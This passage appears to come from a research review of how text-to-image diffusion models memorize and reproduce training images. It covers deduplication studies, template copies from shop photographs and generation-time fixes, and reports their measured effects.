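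The number of images removed as near-duplicates depends heavily on the similarity cut-off. In *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) compared images only within clusters, as OpenAI had, but they clustered the data only once, into 50,000 clusters. They removed 20% of 440 million LAION images with a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.999, 37% with 0.93 and half with 0.88. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon.

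They then trained new versions of CLIP on the remaining images. Deleting 37% of the data did not make the models worse at recognising objects, and deleting half lowered their accuracy by less than 0.5%. Deleting images at random lowered accuracy much more. This agrees with OpenAI's human ratings, but CLIP only matches pictures with captions, so the result may not apply to image generators.

### Exact copies and template copies

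Many of the duplicates that Abbas and colleagues found were product pictures from online shops. Similar pictures also account for much of the copying that remained in later models.

Webster searched several generators for memorized images with a method that needed less computation than the one Carlini and colleagues had used. A model often produces a memorized picture in a single denoising step, while other prompts still give a blur at that point. Webster's program therefore ran one step of Stable Diffusion 1 on the captions of the two million most duplicated images in LAION-2B and kept the 30,000 captions for which that step changed the noise most. For each of these, it ran one step from each of four random starting points and looked for sharp edges that recurred in the same places. Webster generated finished pictures only for the top candidates and compared those with the training images.

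| Model | Deduplicated before training? | Exact copies | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 15 |

Stable Diffusion 2's developers had removed duplicates with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of an image's overall pattern that usually survives small changes such as resaving the file. That model gave 94% fewer exact copies than Stable Diffusion 1 and 53% fewer template copies. (Webster writes that Stable Diffusion 2 gave no exact copies, but the table in the same paper lists four.) Two popular models that other developers had made by further training Stable Diffusion 1 gave 73 and 90 exact copies, so later training on other pictures does not reliably remove memorized images.

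The comparison between the two versions of Stable Diffusion may overstate the benefit of deduplication. The 30,000 candidate captions were those that looked suspicious in version 1, so the search would have missed any image that only version 2 had memorized. Version 2 also has a different text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into numbers, which may have changed what the model copies. DeepFloyd IF, an open generator from 2023, was tested only on the 500 captions that scored highest for Stable Diffusion 1, so its counts don't measure how much it copies overall.

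Template copies, in which one region of the picture differs, often come from shop photographs, such as those that show the same furniture on carpets of many colours. A strict test treats these as different pictures. Suppose the carpet fills 40% of the photograph, and two versions differ by 0.5 in every colour value there and nowhere else. Their root-mean-square distance is

$$\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.5^2} \approx 0.32,$$

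more than twice the 0.15 that Carlini and colleagues allowed for a copy. A deduplication program with a similar rule would keep both versions, along with every other carpet. But the furniture appears in the training data as many times as there are carpets, so the network gets as much practice on that part of the picture as it would from exact duplicates.

Webster therefore masked the varying region before measuring the distance, which is then zero in this example. Webster also had to search all of LAION-2B for the closest match, because the caption for one carpet could produce a picture of another.

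OpenAI's test for duplicates was looser than a perceptual hash. It caught clock pictures that shared a template, and it would probably have caught some of the shop photographs too. But shop photographs of different carpets differ more than pictures of a clock at different times, because a carpet covers much more of the picture than clock hands do. Comparing embeddings can also miss such variants. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2026), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, found that the list of LAION duplicates that Webster and colleagues had made from CLIP embeddings leaves out many variants of the same shop picture. Without knowing OpenAI's cut-off, nobody can tell how many such variants stayed in its data.

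OpenAI's second search could easily have missed the resulting copies, because it covered few captions. A random sample of 50,000 captions from LAION-2B would include only about 50 of the two million Webster started from.

### Known duplicates and ordinary prompts

Somepalli and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, an updated version of Stable Diffusion 2, on groups of known duplicate images. They searched 8 million LAION images with SSCD, a network built to detect copied pictures, and found about 50 groups with at least 250 images each. They then gave version 2.1 and the earlier version 1.4 40 captions from each group. Version 1.4 copied images from some of the groups, while version 2.1 copied from almost none, as OpenAI's explanation predicts.

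Somepalli and colleagues also gave version 2.1 a random sample of 100,000 prompts written by real users. About 1.2% of the outputs had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to some training image, which they treat as a sign of possible copying. One user had asked for a flower made of fire, and the output matched a picture of orchids whose caption doesn't mention fire.

This 1.2% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's zero. A score above 0.5 can mean that only one object matches, and an unreported number of the matches were false alarms caused by plain textures or similar styles. But Somepalli and colleagues compared the outputs with only about 40% of the training images, so they probably missed some real copies. They judged several of the matches to be real, so people can get copies by accident even from a model trained on deduplicated data.

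Somepalli and colleagues also write that others had already seen copying in models trained on deduplicated data, and they cite OpenAI's post as one of two sources. That citation is a mistake, since OpenAI reported no copies after deduplication.

Deduplication can't prevent copying when the dataset is very small. Somepalli and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which models trained without captions copied heavily from small datasets with no duplicates, much as the CIFAR-10 models still copied after deduplication. The copying disappeared when the datasets grew to about 30,000 images, even with the same number of passes over the data.

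### The role of captions

Even in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the number of duplicates did not predict well which groups of duplicates the model would copy. It copied a group only when the captions within it were also alike. Webster similarly found that, among heavily duplicated images, those copied exactly were more likely to have repeated captions. Webster and colleagues had suspected that distinctive captions matter too, after a German headline about Sylvester Stallone produced the same picture from every random starting point.

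Somepalli and colleagues found that repeating images increased copying only when the repeats kept the same caption. When the captions varied, further repetition reduced copying even more. Captions made of random words also led to less copying than captions that described the picture, so a training image is apparently easier to retrieve with a caption that fits it.

Another possible treatment for near-duplicates is to keep them and vary their captions. Somepalli and colleagues used a captioning program to write 20 extra captions for every image, and picked one of the 21 at random each time the image came up in training. The copying score fell from 0.663 to 0.470 for the dataset with repeated images and captions, and from 0.638 to 0.420 for the dataset without duplicates. The method would suit near-duplicates with meaningful differences, such as OpenAI's clocks. But the datasets were small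 and the training runs short, so the effect may not be as large in a model trained from scratch on hundreds of millions of images.

### The test for Stable Diffusion 3

In 2024 Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion 3, ran the closest thing to a repeat of OpenAI's experiment on a large web dataset. Its researchers followed OpenAI's post in clustering their training images, making 16,000 clusters, and used SSCD embeddings to find duplicates within each one. To measure the effect on copying, they trained small models with the architecture of Stable Diffusion 2.1. The baseline data had only exact duplicates removed, while the comparison data also had near-duplicates removed, defined as any pair with an SSCD similarity above 0.5.

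They then repeated Carlini and colleagues' search on both kinds of model, with the same number of captions and images per caption. Removing near-duplicates cut the number of potentially memorized images about fivefold. The reduction was also large when they changed how many nearly identical outputs were needed to flag a caption.

Because these models shared an architecture, comparing them gives better evidence about near-duplicates than comparing Stable Diffusion 1 and 2. The fivefold reduction is also in addition to any reduction from removing exact duplicates, which make up most of the duplicates in LAION-2B. OpenAI reported a larger reduction, but it apparently made one attempt per caption, while Stability AI made 500.

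However, if Stability AI gave both models the same captions, many of those captions were missing from the deduplicated data, as may have happened in OpenAI's second search. The copies counted are also only suspected, because the researchers did not report checking the flagged outputs against the training images.

The search would also miss most template copies because it compares two outputs by the tiles that differ most. Two pictures of the same furniture count as different if the carpet in just one tile is a different colour.

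### Template copies from product names

Except for the test with user prompts, the searches for copies described so far relied on captions from the training data. Yarkoni and colleagues, in work first posted in July 2025, showed that a product name can be enough to make a model produce a copy. They started from print-on-demand shops, which use software to place designs on stock photographs of T-shirts, rugs or phone cases. This creates many pictures that are identical outside the printed area.

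The researchers collected 108 product names, added descriptions such as "floral" or "galaxy", and generated 11,400 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model reproduced at least one template for 43 of the names, and the researchers identified 67 templates in total. A prompt for a blue unisex T-shirt produced the face of a real person, although it didn't include anyone's name.

They then searched 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts from real users for the same product names and found them in 818, or about one in 2,200. The researchers took 35 short prompts containing these names from that collection and a similar one for the image generator Midjourney, and 15 produced template copies. That is a high rate for prompts that weren't written to provoke copying, though the researchers had picked prompts with names they already suspected of triggering it.

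Varied captions gave less protection here than in Somepalli and colleagues' experiments. The shop pictures have many different captions, but these share a product name, and prompting with the name alone can make the model reproduce the photograph. It can also make the model reproduce a photograph of a different product, because shops list products such as picnic blankets and beach towels together.

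The 67 templates are no evidence that deduplication fails, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 was not trained on deduplicated data. But Yarkoni and colleagues also got template copies from DeepFloyd IF and, to a lesser extent, from three newer models: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney 6.1. They give no rates for these models. If Stability AI prepared the data for version 3.5 as it had for version 3, then even deduplicating with a copy-detection network leaves some templates in place.

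The theory that Zhang and colleagues first posted in December 2025, in which a small network stores duplicates but generalises from varied images, offers a possible reason. The network learns the average of a group of varied images and the main ways they differ. If the images in a group differ only in the colour of a carpet, their average contains the furniture. A network that learned these statistics perfectly would generate the same furniture on a carpet of a new colour, which is a template copy.

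Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of memorization inside Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two other diffusion models. Memorized images produced large values in a few of the network's internal units, while other images produced more even values. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a detector based on this difference caught 96% of memorized images with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It could help find images that a model has already memorized, whatever the cause.

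### Fixes at generation time

People who build on a published image model usually have no control over its original training, so they cannot deduplicate the data. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, give this as a reason to leave the trained model as it is and change how it generates pictures. At each denoising step, their program weakens any parts of the prompt that have an unusually strong influence on the picture. It also steers the model away from the picture it would otherwise have produced.

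They tested the method on prompts that gave close copies, and measured the average SSCD similarity between the outputs and the original training images.

| Model and type of copy | Similarity without the fix | Similarity with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, exact copies | 0.875 | 0.079 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, template copies | 0.776 | 0.517 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, template copies | 0.735 | 0.193 |

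The fix almost eliminated the resemblance for exact copies, but template copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4 still scored above 0.5, the level Somepalli and colleagues treat as a sign of copying. Zhao and colleagues did not test exact copies in Stable Diffusion 2.0 because such copies are much rarer in models trained on deduplicated data.

In a test with 500 prompts known to produce copies in older models, only 39 gave a similarity above 0.3, a low threshold, in Stable Diffusion 3.0. This is encouraging, but version 3.0 may have memorized other pictures that these prompts would not bring out. Deduplication may not fully explain the result, because Stability AI had also changed the architecture and replaced half of the training captions with machine-written ones.

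Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, tried to reduce copying by spreading the influence of each part of the prompt over its neighbours and then strengthening the prompt's actual words. They tested this method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 and on DeepFloyd IF. For DeepFloyd IF, they generated three images from each of 48 prompts that Webster had linked to template copies. The unmodified model produced template copies in 56 of the 144 images, although its developers had deduplicated the training data. The method reduced this number to 29, but the images matched their prompts less well.

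The system cards in which OpenAI describes its safety testing of DALL·E 3 (2023), ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026) report no test for regurgitation.
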